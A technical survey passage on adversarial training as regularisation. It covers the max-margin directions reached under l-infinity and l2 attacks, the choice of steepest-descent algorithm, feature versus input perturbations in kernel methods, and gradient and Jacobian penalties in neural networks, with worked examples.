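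Without an attack, the first point limits the margin, so the max-margin direction points straight at it and is about $(0.894,\,0.447)$. With the attack, as long as both weights are positive, the worst perturbation subtracts $1/4$ from every coordinate, which moves the points to $(1/4,\,0)$ and $(1/4,\,1/4)$. The first point still limits the margin, but its second coordinate is now zero, so putting weight on the second feature no longer helps. The robust max-margin direction is therefore $(1,0)$.

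The direction $(1,0)$ is only slightly more robust on the training points than $(0.894,\,0.447)$. It classifies both points correctly for any radius below 0.5, compared with about 0.417 for $(0.894,\,0.447)$.

Gradient descent approaches $(1,0)$ very slowly. Both perturbed points push the first weight up, but their push weakens exponentially as that weight grows, so after $t$ steps it is about $4\ln t$. Only the second point pushes the second weight up, and the first weight's growth has already weakened that push to roughly $1/t$. The second weight therefore keeps growing, but only as $4\ln\ln t$, so its ratio to the first tends to zero. If we ignore the constants, the ratio is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

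The $\ell_1$ term from the attack thus removes the second feature in the limit, even though gradient descent has an $\ell_2$ geometry and does not favour sparse weights. But if training stops at a realistic time, the second weight is still sizeable.

### Large steps

Li and colleagues' theorem for $\ell_\infty$ attacks requires step sizes exponentially small in the dimension, which nobody uses. Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent on the attacked logistic loss converges to the same direction with any constant step size, provided the perturbed data are separable. They split the weight vector into a part along the robust max-margin direction, which grows at least as fast as $\ln t$, and a perpendicular part, which grows no faster than $\ln\ln t$. The error in direction is therefore at most of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, an improvement on the earlier $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$. The two-point dataset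 attains this rate, so no better rate holds in general.

The loss converges less reliably than the direction. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, a large step size can make the loss fluctuate at first, but it eventually decreases steadily, and a step size tuned to a run of $T$ steps can bring it down to about $1/T^2$. Feng and Paudice showed that adversarial training has no such guarantee. For any radius below 2 and any large enough $T$, they built a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps stays above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss also rises infinitely many times.

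Their dataset has a single example with one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones, all smaller than the radius. The weights on the tiny features should be zero, but the $\ell_1$ norm has a kink at zero and a step of fixed size overshoots it, so these weights keep changing sign. Together, their small errors can outweigh the progress on the large feature. The same overshooting may explain why Chalasani and colleagues found many tiny but nonzero weights after adversarial training.

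The construction is extreme. At a radius of 1, the shortest run the theorem covers is 65 steps, and its dataset has about 286 million features. For any fixed dataset, the loss still falls at roughly $1/t$. The theorem rules out a single rate that holds for all datasets, but it does not show that training usually fails.

Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss as the weights vary, in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. When the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size, gradient descent overshoots by more than it corrects. In ordinary training, sharpness typically rises to about that value and hovers there. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. They saw this in four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.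 Random perturbations of the inputs did not produce the decline, so changing the data at every step is not enough to cause it. They proved a similar effect in a model with two parameters, but the cause in full-sized networks is still unknown.

### Matching the algorithm to the attack

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, and the methods differ in the norm used to measure size. With the $\ell_1$ norm the method is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

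In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues extended Li and colleagues' result to the whole family of steepest descent methods, for the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. Steepest descent in the $\ell_r$ norm converges in direction to the weight vector with the smallest $\ell_r$ norm among those whose attacked margins are all at least 1. Coordinate descent therefore matches an $\ell_\infty$ attack, because both favour a small $\ell_1$ norm. Gradient descent does not match it, and Tsilivis and colleagues argue that this mismatch can raise robust test error.

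Their argument uses an upper bound on robust test error. If the true weights are $\beta^*$, an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds a term proportional to $\delta\|\beta^*\|_1/\sqrt n$ for the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, and to $\delta\sqrt p\,\|\beta^*\|_2/\sqrt n$ for the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm. Suppose four of 512 features have a true weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. The $\ell_1$ norm is then 4, while $\sqrt p$ times the $\ell_2$ norm is about 45, so the attack adds about eleven times as much to the bound for gradient descent's minimum-$\ell_2$ solution as for the minimum-$\ell_1$ one. If all 512 true weights are equal in size, the two terms are the same.

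Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, gradient descent can have lower robust test error than the matched algorithm when most features matter but each input has only a few non-zero entries. The bound also has a term for unperturbed inputs, which favours a small $\ell_2$ norm in this case.

To test the argument, Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on synthetic data with 512 features, using attack radii small enough that the training data remained separable. When all features mattered and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and gradient descent generalised about equally well without an attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with few training examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. This supports the claim that the algorithm matters, but it also shows that the bound is loose, since it predicts little difference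 for such data. In the same setting, at half the largest separable radius, gradient descent had the smaller gap on clean inputs despite doing worse on robust error.

The architecture can also change the implicit bias. A diagonal linear network writes each weight as a difference of two squares, $\beta_j=u_j^2-v_j^2$, and runs gradient descent on $u$ and $v$. It can represent the same classifiers as before, but a weight of 4 now needs only $u_j=2$, which adds 4 to the squared length of the parameters. The smallest possible squared length for a given $\beta$ is therefore $\|\beta\|_1$, so gradient descent's bias towards short parameter vectors becomes a bias towards a small $\ell_1$ norm. In the synthetic experiments this network, like coordinate descent, outperformed plain gradient descent under attack. The proof is weaker here, because it shows convergence only to a point that satisfies the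 first-order conditions for the smallest norm, which might not be the global minimum.

That proof relies on a theorem from Lyu and Zhu (2022), *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They also proved that in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together, the product converges to the max-margin direction of the *original* data. This agrees with the single-layer result under an $\ell_2$ attack. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, one would expect the robust direction instead, because the smallest parameter norm that gives overall weights $\beta$ depends only on $\|\beta\|_2$. Adding layers should therefore preserve gradient descent's $\ell_2$ preference without cancelling the attack's $\ell_1$ term. For nonlinear networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of $c$ when all their weights are multiplied by $c > 0$, Lyu and Zhu proved that training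 approaches a first-order point of a problem that maximises the margin on adversarial examples.

The network experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues only partly support the idea of matching. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using small subsets of MNIST. Without an attack, gradient descent and sign descent gave similar test accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, sign descent averaged 4.11 percentage points higher over three runs, although both methods fitted every attacked training example. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better, and the difference grew as the radius increased or the number of examples fell.

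Coordinate descent has the $\ell_1$ geometry that matches an $\ell_\infty$ attack, but it was hard to run on networks, so Tsilivis and colleagues used sign descent, which has an $\ell_\infty$ geometry. Their experiments show that the choice of algorithm affects robustness more under attack than without one, but they do not test whether a matched algorithm is best. Feng and Paudice's newer experiments use larger networks but only gradient descent, so they do not test this either.

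### What comes from the objective and what from the algorithm

For a linear classifier trained by gradient descent, one can write the two influences as a single penalty. Let $\gamma$ be the largest attacked margin that a weight vector of length 1 can achieve. If we scale $\beta$ so that its smallest clean margin is 1, its attacked margin per unit length is $(1-\delta\|\beta\|_*)/\|\beta\|_2$. This is at most $\gamma$, so $\gamma\|\beta\|_2+\delta\|\beta\|_*$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only for the robust max-margin direction. That direction therefore solves

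$$\min_\beta\ \|\beta\|_2+\frac{\delta}{\gamma}\|\beta\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_ix_i^\top\beta\ge1\ \text{for every } i.$$

The first norm comes from the algorithm and the second from the objective. Li et al. and Tsilivis et al. both give this form but don't work out the coefficient, which depends on the data through $\gamma$. As the radius approaches $\delta_{\max}$, $\gamma$ shrinks to zero, so the attack's norm increasingly dominates.

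On the two-point dataset, we can work out the limiting direction for each algorithm:

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Coordinate descent | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.936, 0.351) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 0.2 | (1, 0) | (0.986, 0.164) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| 0.3 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Without an attack, the algorithm alone determines the direction. At a radius of 0.3, all three algorithms give the same direction, even though the perturbed data remain separable up to 0.5. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that the choice of algorithm never matters at $\delta_{\max}$, because every direction that still separates the perturbed data is equally good in every norm.

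Beyond $\delta_{\max}$ the objective has a finite minimum, and the algorithm affects only how quickly and closely training approaches it. Galloway and colleagues' linear classifier of 3s and 7s was probably in this range, judging by its many errors under attack. But when a network can fit every attacked training example, the choice of algorithm and architecture can change which classifier training produces.

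## Does the argument extend to kernel methods?

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so a penalty on its weights is also a penalty on how much an attack can change its output. Kernel methods fit curved functions, but they are still linear in a transformed version of the input. If the attack perturbs the transformed input, the derivation for linear models holds exactly. But a real attacker perturbs the input itself, so adversarial training penalises the function's slope at the training points, which can increase the function's norm.

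### Kernels, feature maps and the function norm

A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|_2^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length scale $h$ sets how quickly it falls.

Every valid kernel has a feature map $\phi$, which turns an input into a longer list of numbers so that $k(x,x')$ is the inner product $\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$. For a quadratic kernel, the features are the input's coordinates and their products. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features. A kernel model has one weight per feature and predicts $f(x)=\langle f,\phi(x)\rangle$, where $f$ denotes both the function and its list of weights. The function norm $\|f\|$ is the Euclidean length of that list.

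Kernel ridge regression minimises the mean squared error plus $\lambda\|f\|^2$. Its solution is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_ik(x,x_i)$, with squared norm $\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_jk(x_i,x_j)$. A computer can therefore fit $f$ using the $n\times n$ table of kernel values, without writing out the features.

The norm limits how fast the function can change:

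$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\cdot\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|.$$

Suppose a model with a Gaussian kernel and bandwidth $h=1$ must output $-1$ at one input and $1$ at another. If the inputs are far apart, the smallest possible norm is 1.41. It rises to 2.25 when the inputs are 1 apart and to 10.05 when they are 0.2 apart, because the function must change more steeply between them.

### Perturbing the features

Adding a perturbation $d$ to the features changes the prediction from $f(x)$ to $f(x)+\langle f,d\rangle$. If $\|d\|\le\delta$, the possible shifts are again an interval, from $-\delta\|f\|$ to $\delta\|f\|$, so the worst squared loss is

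$$\max_{\|d\|\le\delta}\bigl(y-\langle f,\phi(x)+d\rangle\bigr)^2=\bigl(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|\bigr)^2.$$

This is the linear formula for an $\ell_2$ attack, with the function norm in place of the length of the weight vector. Ribeiro and colleagues proved it in 2025 and solved the resulting training problem with a short sequence of reweighted kernel ridge regressions. The interpolation threshold also carries over, because the solution lies in the span of $n$ feature vectors, so the problem is equivalent to an ordinary linear one.

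The argument also extends to models that combine several kernels. Suppose the model is a sum of functions $f_j$, one per kernel, and the attack can perturb every kernel's features simultaneously, each by up to $\delta$. The penalty inside the square then becomes $\delta\sum_j\|f_j\|$. This penalty can set a whole function $f_j$ to zero, just as the $\ell_1$ penalty from an $\ell_\infty$ attack can set single weights to zero.

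For classification, Xu and colleagues showed as early as 2008 that the standard kernel support vector machine minimises the worst-case hinge loss under feature perturbations whose sizes have a bounded sum. Most implementations penalise $\|f\|^2$ rather than $\|f\|$, but the two versions have the same solutions once the penalty strength is adjusted.

### What a feature radius covers

Under an input attack, the prediction becomes $f(x+\Delta x)$, which can rise and fall several times within the allowed ball. The possible predictions still form an interval, but finding its ends requires finding the maximum and minimum of $f$ over the ball, often in many dimensions, and gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. The outer problem is still convex in $f$, but this is little help if we can't evaluate the objective exactly.

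The feature attack gives an upper bound on the input attack. Moving the input from $x$ to $x+\Delta x$ changes the features by $\phi(x+\Delta x)-\phi(x)$. If the length of this change is at most $\delta$, the feature attack allows the same change, along with many others, so its worst case is at least as bad. A model with a low feature-attack loss therefore also has a low loss under every such input perturbation.

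For the Gaussian kernel, the squared length of the change is $2-2k(x,x+\Delta x)$. A feature radius of $\delta<\sqrt2$ therefore covers input perturbations up to

$$\|\Delta x\|_2\le h\sqrt{2\log\frac{2}{2-\delta^2}},$$

which is very close to $\delta h$ when $\delta$ is small. A feature radius of 0.1 covers an input radius of $0.1h$. (The table that Ribeiro and colleagues printed leaves out the square on $\delta$, which would give $0.32h$ and overstate the protection about threefold.) No two inputs have features more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so a feature radius of $\sqrt2$ covers every input perturbation there is.

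The bound can be very loose, because most feature perturbations do not correspond to any input. Take $f(x)=k(x,x_1)$, a single bump of height 1 and norm 1 centred on the training input $x_1$. A feature attack of size 0.1 lowers the prediction at $x_1$ by 0.1. Input perturbations that move the features by at most 0.1 can lower it only to 0.995, because the top of the bump is nearly flat, so the feature attack overstates the possible drop by a factor of 20.

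Xu and colleagues also proposed a theorem that directly relates robustness in the input space to robustness in the feature space. In *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines" by H. Xu*, Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) objected to the claim that the feature vectors of real inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the feature space, and gave the Gaussian kernel as a counterexample. Under that kernel every input has a feature vector of length 1, so these vectors cannot come arbitrarily close to points of any other length.

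### Why a radius of $1/\sqrt n$ adapts to the noise

On clean data, the advantage of adversarial training over kernel ridge regression is that the radius needs less tuning. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\sigma w_i$, where $f^*$ is the true function, with norm $R=\|f^*\|$, $\sigma$ is the noise level and the $w_i$ have a mean square of 1. As in the linear case, they bound the in-sample error.

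The bounds depend on how well a function of norm 1 can imitate the noise,

$$\kappa=\sup_{\|g\|\le1}\frac1n\sum_iw_ig(x_i)=\frac1n\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jk(x_i,x_j)}.$$

If the noise is independent from one example to the next and $k(x,x)=1$, the double sum has expectation $n$, so $\kappa$ is typically about $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the number of input dimensions. Up to constants, the bounds are then:

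| Method | Setting | In-sample error at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on features | $\delta\propto 1/\sqrt n$ | $\sigma R/\sqrt n+R^2/n$ |
| Kernel ridge, noise level known | $\lambda\propto(\sigma/R)/\sqrt n$ | $\sigma R/\sqrt n$ |
| Kernel ridge, noise level unknown | $\lambda\propto 1/\sqrt n$ | $(\sigma^2+R^2)/\sqrt n$ |

When $\sigma/R$ is unknown, the ridge bound is worse by a factor of $\sigma/R+R/\sigma$. This factor is 2 when noise and signal are equally large and about 10 when one is ten times the other. These are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that untuned ridge regression performs this badly.

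The radius $\delta$ can be set without knowing the noise level because, as in the linear case, the residuals in the penalty estimate it. In the reweighted ridge problem, $\delta$ multiplies the ratio of the mean absolute residual to $\|f\|$, which is roughly $\sigma/R$ when the fit is good. With $\delta\propto1/\sqrt n$, this gives the penalty that someone who knew $\sigma$ and $R$ would choose for ridge regression.

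The same paper gives a faster rate for Matérn kernels, which range from the rough exponential kernel to the smooth Gaussian one. It claims this rate for any sufficiently small radius. That cannot be right as stated, because a small enough radius gives an interpolator, whose in-sample error does not fall as $n$ grows. Ribeiro and colleagues describe part of this derivation as informal, and the $1/\sqrt n$ result does not depend on it.

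In simulations, the default radius adapted well to a smooth target and less well to a rough one. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2 and a sine wave as the target, test error fell as $n^{-1.08}$ both for adversarial training and for ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. With a square wave, it fell as $n^{-0.37}$ for adversarial training and $n^{-0.63}$ for ridge, so ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.3 for adversarial training and 4.3 for ridge.

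### Results on clean and attacked data

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on the Abalone data, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from eight physical measurements. The attacks at test time perturbed the inputs, regardless of which space was perturbed during training. The table gives the $R^2$ of each method.

| Training method | Clean | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.1 |
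|---|---|---|---|
| Features, default radius ($\propto1/\sqrt n$) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Features, radius 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Features, radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Inputs, $\ell_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Inputs, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default radius matches tuned ridge regression on clean data and does much better under attack. With this default, cross-validation is needed only to choose the kernel's length scale. The advantage under attack was similar on the wine quality and crime rate data, but for the 442 diabetes patients the $\ell_2$ results were 0.31 and 0.29, with heavily overlapping ranges.

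A feature radius of 0.1 is far too large for clean accuracy, which drops to 0.38. By comparison, $1/\sqrt n$ is only about 0.015 for the roughly 4,000 shellfish. The larger radius helps only under the strong $\ell_\infty$ attack, where $R^2$ is 0.30. An $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.1 on the inputs is much weaker than a feature attack of the same radius, because the feature attack can also make changes that no input produces.

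The last two rows are surprising. Training directly against input perturbations gave almost no protection, even against the kind of attack it was meant for. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature version is easier to optimise, which is plausible, since they ran the input version for only 300 passes through the data with approximate attacks. But the experiment doesn't show whether training failed to minimise the loss or reached a minimiser that generalises badly, and there are theoretical reasons to expect the second as well. The paper also gives the input version's training radius as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table.

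### When the attack perturbs the inputs

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, studied input perturbations with an explicit ridge term $\lambda\|f\|^2$ added to the objective. For a small $\ell_2$ radius, the function is nearly straight within the allowed ball, and the objective is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i\bigl(|y_i-f(x_i)|+\delta\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2\bigr)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

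The penalty inside the square is now the function's slope at each training input instead of the norm of the whole function. In a linear model the slope is the weight vector, so the two penalties are identical. But a curved function can be flat at every training input and steep elsewhere, so the two penalties can differ.

They worked out what happens as $\delta$ and $\lambda$ shrink together. Let $\hat f_\lambda$ be the ordinary kernel ridge solution, and let $\Sigma$ be the operator for which $\langle f,\Sigma f\rangle$ is the mean squared slope at the training inputs. Let $P$ project onto the functions built from kernels at the training inputs, and $P_\perp$ onto the functions that are zero at all of those inputs. The trained function approaches

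$$\hat f_\lambda-\Bigl(P_\perp\Sigma P_\perp+\frac{\lambda}{\delta^2}I\Bigr)^{-1}P_\perp\Sigma P\hat f_\lambda.$$

The printed formula has a plus sign, which contradicts the lemma it relies on. The approximation is accurate when $\lambda$ lies between a large multiple of $\delta^{2.5}$ and a small multiple of $\delta$. For random noise the formula is the same, except that the noise's covariance enters $\Sigma$. The cross term that distinguishes a worst-case attack from noise vanishes here because the model fits every label.

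In the limit, the formula describes the solution of a simpler problem:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{\delta^2}\|f\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{for every }i.$$

The outcome depends on the ratio $\lambda/\delta^2$. When the ratio is large, training returns the minimum-norm interpolator. When it is close to zero, training makes the function as flat as possible at the training inputs, regardless of its norm.

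The two inputs from before are at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, with labels $-1$ and $1$, and the kernel is Gaussian with $h=1$. The straight line through these points has slope 2. The minimum-norm interpolator has norm 2.25, with slope 1.54 at the two inputs and 2.24 halfway between them. The minimum-norm interpolator that is also flat at both inputs has norm 8.84 and slope 3.11 halfway between them. Adversarial training on the *features* returns the first interpolator at any positive radius below 0.44. Adversarial training on the *inputs*, with a small radius and a negligible ridge term, moves towards the flat one.

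With more inputs, the error can be much larger. Zhang and Li analysed a quadratic kernel with one training input along each coordinate axis. Suppose there are 100 of these inputs, all with label 1, and the true function is $s$, the sum of the coordinates. The flat solution is $2s-s^2$, which equals 1 and has zero slope at every training input. At the point whose coordinates are all 0.1, which is as far from the origin as the training inputs, the true value is 10 and the flat solution predicts $-80$.

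They measured generalisation by clean error, and robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope anywhere in the domain. For broad classes of kernel, they proved that too small a $\lambda$ gives a larger Lipschitz constant than standard kernel regression with no ridge term. In the special cases of two nearby points and the quadratic kernel, clean error is higher too. For these cases they also state that some $\lambda$ of order $\delta^2$ makes both quantities lower than in standard regression. The two-point claim needs an extra condition, because in the example above the middle is at least as steep as in the minimum-norm interpolator for every $\lambda$. They do not prove an improvement for general kernels.

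Simulations support the improvement better than the theorems do. With random perturbations of three-dimensional inputs, clean error and the Lipschitz constant both fell as $\lambda$ rose from zero and reached a minimum at $\lambda$ of order $\delta^2$, after which clean error rose again. At the best $\lambda$, the results beat standard regression. For adversarial training, Zhang and Li used early stopping in place of the ridge term. Test error fell from 0.238 after 10 steps to 0.136 after 1,000, then rose to 0.151 by step 30,000. The estimated Lipschitz constant also fell and then rose. The attack used the worst of a set of random perturbations, which is weaker than a true worst-case attack.

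On MNIST digits, the harm from too little regularisation almost disappeared. With 100 training images of 2s and 7s and random perturbations, test error was 0.162 at the smallest $\lambda$ tested and 0.160 at the best $\lambda$, against 0.215 for standard regression. Zhang and Li suspect numerical problems are the cause. Another possible reason is that they used 40 perturbations per image, which can flatten the function in at most 40 of the 784 pixel directions.

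These results narrow the claim that adversarial training regularises. When applied to the inputs of a kernel model, it limits the function's slope near the training data but not its norm, which has to be limited in some other way. However, the theory assumes a perturbation radius much smaller than the gaps between training inputs. Zhang and Li acknowledge that a fixed radius may be more realistic for large datasets, where the balls around neighbouring inputs can overlap and the function has less room to be steep between them.

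### The kernel norm in deep networks

The same gap between local slope and global norm appears when researchers treat a neural network as a kernel model. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2018) uses a multi-layer kernel whose function space contains convolutional networks with slightly smoothed activation functions. The kernel's feature map never increases the distance between two inputs, so a ball of radius $\delta$ around an input's features contains the features of every perturbed input within Euclidean distance $\delta$.

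Nobody can compute the norm of such a network exactly, but it has bounds on both sides. The largest stretching factors of the layers, their spectral norms, give an upper bound. The largest change that a perturbation of length 1 can make to the output gives a lower bound. Adversarial training belongs with the lower bounds, since for hinge or logistic loss

$$\max_{\|\Delta x\|_2\le\delta}\ell\bigl(f(x+\Delta x)\bigr)\le\ell\bigl(f(x)\bigr)+\delta\|f\|.$$

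Making the left side small does not force the right side to be small. Bietti and colleagues warn that the network may become stable around the training examples while its norm grows to fit the data, as happens in the two-point example.

The norm $\|f\|$ matters for robustness on fresh inputs. For any $m>0$, with high probability, the robust error at radius $\delta$ is at most the share of training examples with a margin below $m+2\delta\|f\|$, plus a term of order $\|f\|/(m\sqrt n)$, up to logarithmic factors. A large norm makes both parts worse. Using the bound as a guarantee requires an upper limit on the norm, which adversarial training does not provide.

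Their experiments used networks that are small by today's standards and compared the penalties on clean accuracy with little data. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and standard data augmentation, an 11-layer network reached 51.3% with either weight decay or adversarial training, 54.1% with capped spectral norms, and 54.2% with the cap and adversarial training combined. On tasks of recognising related proteins from 100 sequences each, the average scores without augmentation were 0.43 for weight decay, 0.49 for adversarial training, 0.58 for the cap and 0.62 for the combination. Under adversarial attack the order reversed, because capping the spectral norms alone did not make networks robust. The cap helped only when combined with a method that acts near the data.

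### How robust kernel classifiers are in practice

More recently, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) also found that a norm penalty by itself does little for the robustness of kernel classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, they varied the ridge penalty and saw little effect on accuracy under attack until the penalty was very large, at which point robustness improved but clean accuracy fell.

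They regard feature-space training as often too conservative and approximated training on the inputs instead. For a loss $\ell_i$ and an $\ell_\infty$ attack on a two-class model, a first-order approximation gives

$$\sum_i\Bigl[\ell_i\bigl(f(x_i)\bigr)+\delta\,\bigl|\ell_i'\bigl(f(x_i)\bigr)\bigr|\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1\Bigr]+\frac\lambda2\|f\|^2.$$

The solution is now a sum of kernels and their derivatives at the training inputs. The derivatives let the function change its slope at a point without changing its value there.

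This objective is not convex, because the slope of the loss multiplies the slope of the function. Yadav and colleagues replaced the slope of the loss with its largest possible value, which is 1 for logistic loss. This makes the problem convex, but the penalty's strength no longer depends on the fit, so it doesn't fade as the model's confidence grows. The penalty is still data-dependent in Roth and colleagues' sense, because it acts at the training inputs.

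The approximate training made Gaussian kernel logistic regression more robust in the tests, but the plain version was already hard to attack. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the plain version kept 73.4% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 40/255, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. That attack is severe, and networks trained against smaller ones may do poorly under it. In the Fashion-MNIST comparison, for example, the training radius was 8/255.

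Kernel logistic regression was also among the least accurate models on clean data. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained version had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models compared, and the plain Gaussian version had the second lowest. The kernel alone does not explain the robustness, since Gaussian kernel ridge regression kept only 12.5% accuracy on KMNIST under the same attack. The two methods differ in their loss and in how Yadav and colleagues tuned them, and the experiments do not show which difference matters.

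Shorter length scales made the classifiers more robust, which the norm bound does not predict. For a function of given norm, the bound guarantees less protection as the length scale $h$ shrinks, because a feature radius of $\delta$ covers an input radius of only about $\delta h$. The classifiers may have become more robust because a classifier made of narrow bumps behaves like a nearest-neighbour rule, which puts its boundary midway between training examples of different classes. The function can then be steep or change a lot under attack without the predicted class changing.

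The kernel machines' advantage over networks was also smaller on harder images. On CIFAR-10, they beat fully connected networks by up to 4 percentage points in four of five randomly chosen pairs of classes. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines under $\ell_2$ attacks and better under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

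## How far does the argument hold for neural networks?

A smooth neural network is nearly linear close to any one input, even though it is nonlinear overall. If the radius is small enough, the argument for linear models applies around each training input, with a different slope at each one.

### The slope of the loss

The input gradient $\nabla_xL$ lists how fast the loss changes as each input coordinate changes. To first order, a perturbation $\Delta x$ changes the loss by $\Delta x^\top\nabla_xL$. The largest such change within the radius is $\delta$ times the dual norm of the gradient, so

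$$\max_{\|\Delta x\|\le\delta}L(x+\Delta x)\;\approx\;L(x)+\delta\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_*.$$

Input-gradient regularisation minimises the right-hand side instead of the left. Lyu, Huang and Liang built a family of such penalties in 2015. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same expansion in 2019 to study how a network's vulnerability depends on the number of input coordinates.

The penalty depends on how well the network fits the data, as it does in a linear model. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, derive the penalty for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. This loss equals $-\log p$ when the network gives the correct label probability $p$, and the penalty is $\delta\|\nabla_xp\|_*/p$. For the same $\|\nabla_xp\|_*$, the penalty is ten times larger at $p=0.1$ than at $p=1$.

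The expansion keeps the cross term but drops the term in $\delta^2$, so it omits curvature. This matters even for a linear model because the squared loss is curved. In the running example, the $\ell_2$ attack shifts the prediction by 0.5. With a residual of 2, the expansion gives an attacked loss of 6, close to the true 6.25. With a residual of 0.1, it gives 0.11 instead of 0.36. With a residual of zero, it gives no penalty, although the attack raises the loss to 0.25.

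In a network, the slope of the loss can also change between the training input and the edge of the ball. Suppose the loss stays flat until the input has moved 0.05 in some direction, then rises with slope 10. The gradient at the training input is zero, so the penalty is zero too, but an attack of radius 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5.

Helland and VanHoudnos state that the expansion's error is proportional to the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation. That length is not small in standard image experiments. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the usual $\ell_\infty$ attack can change each by up to 8/255, so the length can reach 1.74.

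A good approximation to the objective also need not have the same minimiser. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, make this point about earlier work that proved the expansion for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The proof shows that the objective and its approximation agree as the radius shrinks, but does not relate their minimisers.

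### The Jacobian and the power method

A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and a final formula turns the logits into probabilities. For a small perturbation, the logits change by about $J\Delta x$, where $J$ is the network's Jacobian at that input. The most that a perturbation of size 1 can change them is the operator norm,

$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q,$$

where $p$ is the norm on the input and $q$ the norm on the logits. If the model is linear with a single output, this is the dual norm of its weights. If $p=q=2$, it is the largest singular value of $J$, the greatest factor by which $J$ can lengthen a vector.

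Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, such a network is exactly linear, and its Jacobian is the product of its weight matrices with the inactive units removed. Input space therefore divides into regions, each with a constant Jacobian.

The power method finds the largest singular value by multiplying a vector by $J$, then by its transpose $J^\top$, and repeating. Take

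$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and start from $(1,1)$. Multiplying by $J$ gives $(3,1)$, and multiplying by $J^\top$ gives $(9,1)$. A second round gives $(81,1)$. The vector turns towards $(1,0)$, the direction that $J$ stretches most. The stretch along the current direction is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two, against a true maximum of 3.

Projected gradient ascent does much the same thing. A forward pass through the network multiplies the current perturbation by $J$, and the backward pass that computes the gradient multiplies by $J^\top$. Roth and colleagues made this correspondence precise for the training objective

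$$L(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta x\|_p\le\delta}\|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)\|_q,$$

where $f$ gives the logits. They proved that training on it by projected gradient ascent is equivalent to training on $L(x)+\lambda\delta\|J\|_{p,q}$ by the power method, under these conditions:

- The whole ball of radius $\delta$ around each training input lies inside one linear region of a ReLU network.
- The attack's step size is unbounded, so each step discards the previous perturbation and lands on the edge of the ball.
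- The attack maximises the $\ell_q$ distance between the clean and the perturbed logits, and $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or $\infty$.

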